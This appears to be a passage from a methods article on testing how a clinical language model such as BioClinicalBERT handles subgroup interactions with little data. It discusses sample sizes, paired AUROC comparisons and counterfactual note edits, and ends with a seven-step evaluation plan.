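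Real studies often have far too few patients in each subgroup to compare performance reliably. In *Beyond Sarcopenia*, a study of 130 people after COVID-19, the AUROC was 0.64 for one sex and 0.75 for the other, but the intervals were 0.45 to 0.82 and 0.61 to 0.88. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a kidney injury model for which a standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients. A random sample of 511 would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have the outcome.

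Comparing two models on the same patients is easier than comparing subgroups, because patients who are hard for one model to rank are often hard for the other. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.041 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.026, compared with 0.058 for two separate subgroups of this size. A small study can therefore estimate the difference between BioClinicalBERT and word counts within group B more precisely than the difference between groups A and B.

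Paired edits need even fewer patients, because each note is its own control and calculating $D$ requires no outcomes. If $D$ has a standard deviation of 0.6 between notes, its average over 200 notes has a standard error of 0.04. Researchers need outcomes only to check whether the model's $D$ is right.

### An order for a team with limited data

1. Choose one signal and two groups in advance, on medical grounds. Count the outcomes in all four combinations, and estimate the true interaction from structured data. If the estimate is too uncertain to show even its direction, choose a more common signal or find more patients.
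2. Train the baselines and BioClinicalBERT on the same text. If phrases and a product term do as well as the transformer overall and in group B, the hospital may not need the transformer.
3. Run the paired edits on about 200 notes, with placebo edits and the single-word control. Change headings and templates in the same notes to test invariance.
4. Compare the sign and rough size of $D$ with the real interaction, and check calibration in the four groups on unedited notes.
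5. If $D$ is near zero, retrain on the original and altered data to find out whether the model can learn the interaction at all.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at a second hospital before using the model there.
7. Leave shuffling and the search for internal features until last. Shuffling can't settle the question, and looking for a feature that combines two facts makes sense only after the edits have shown that the model combines them.
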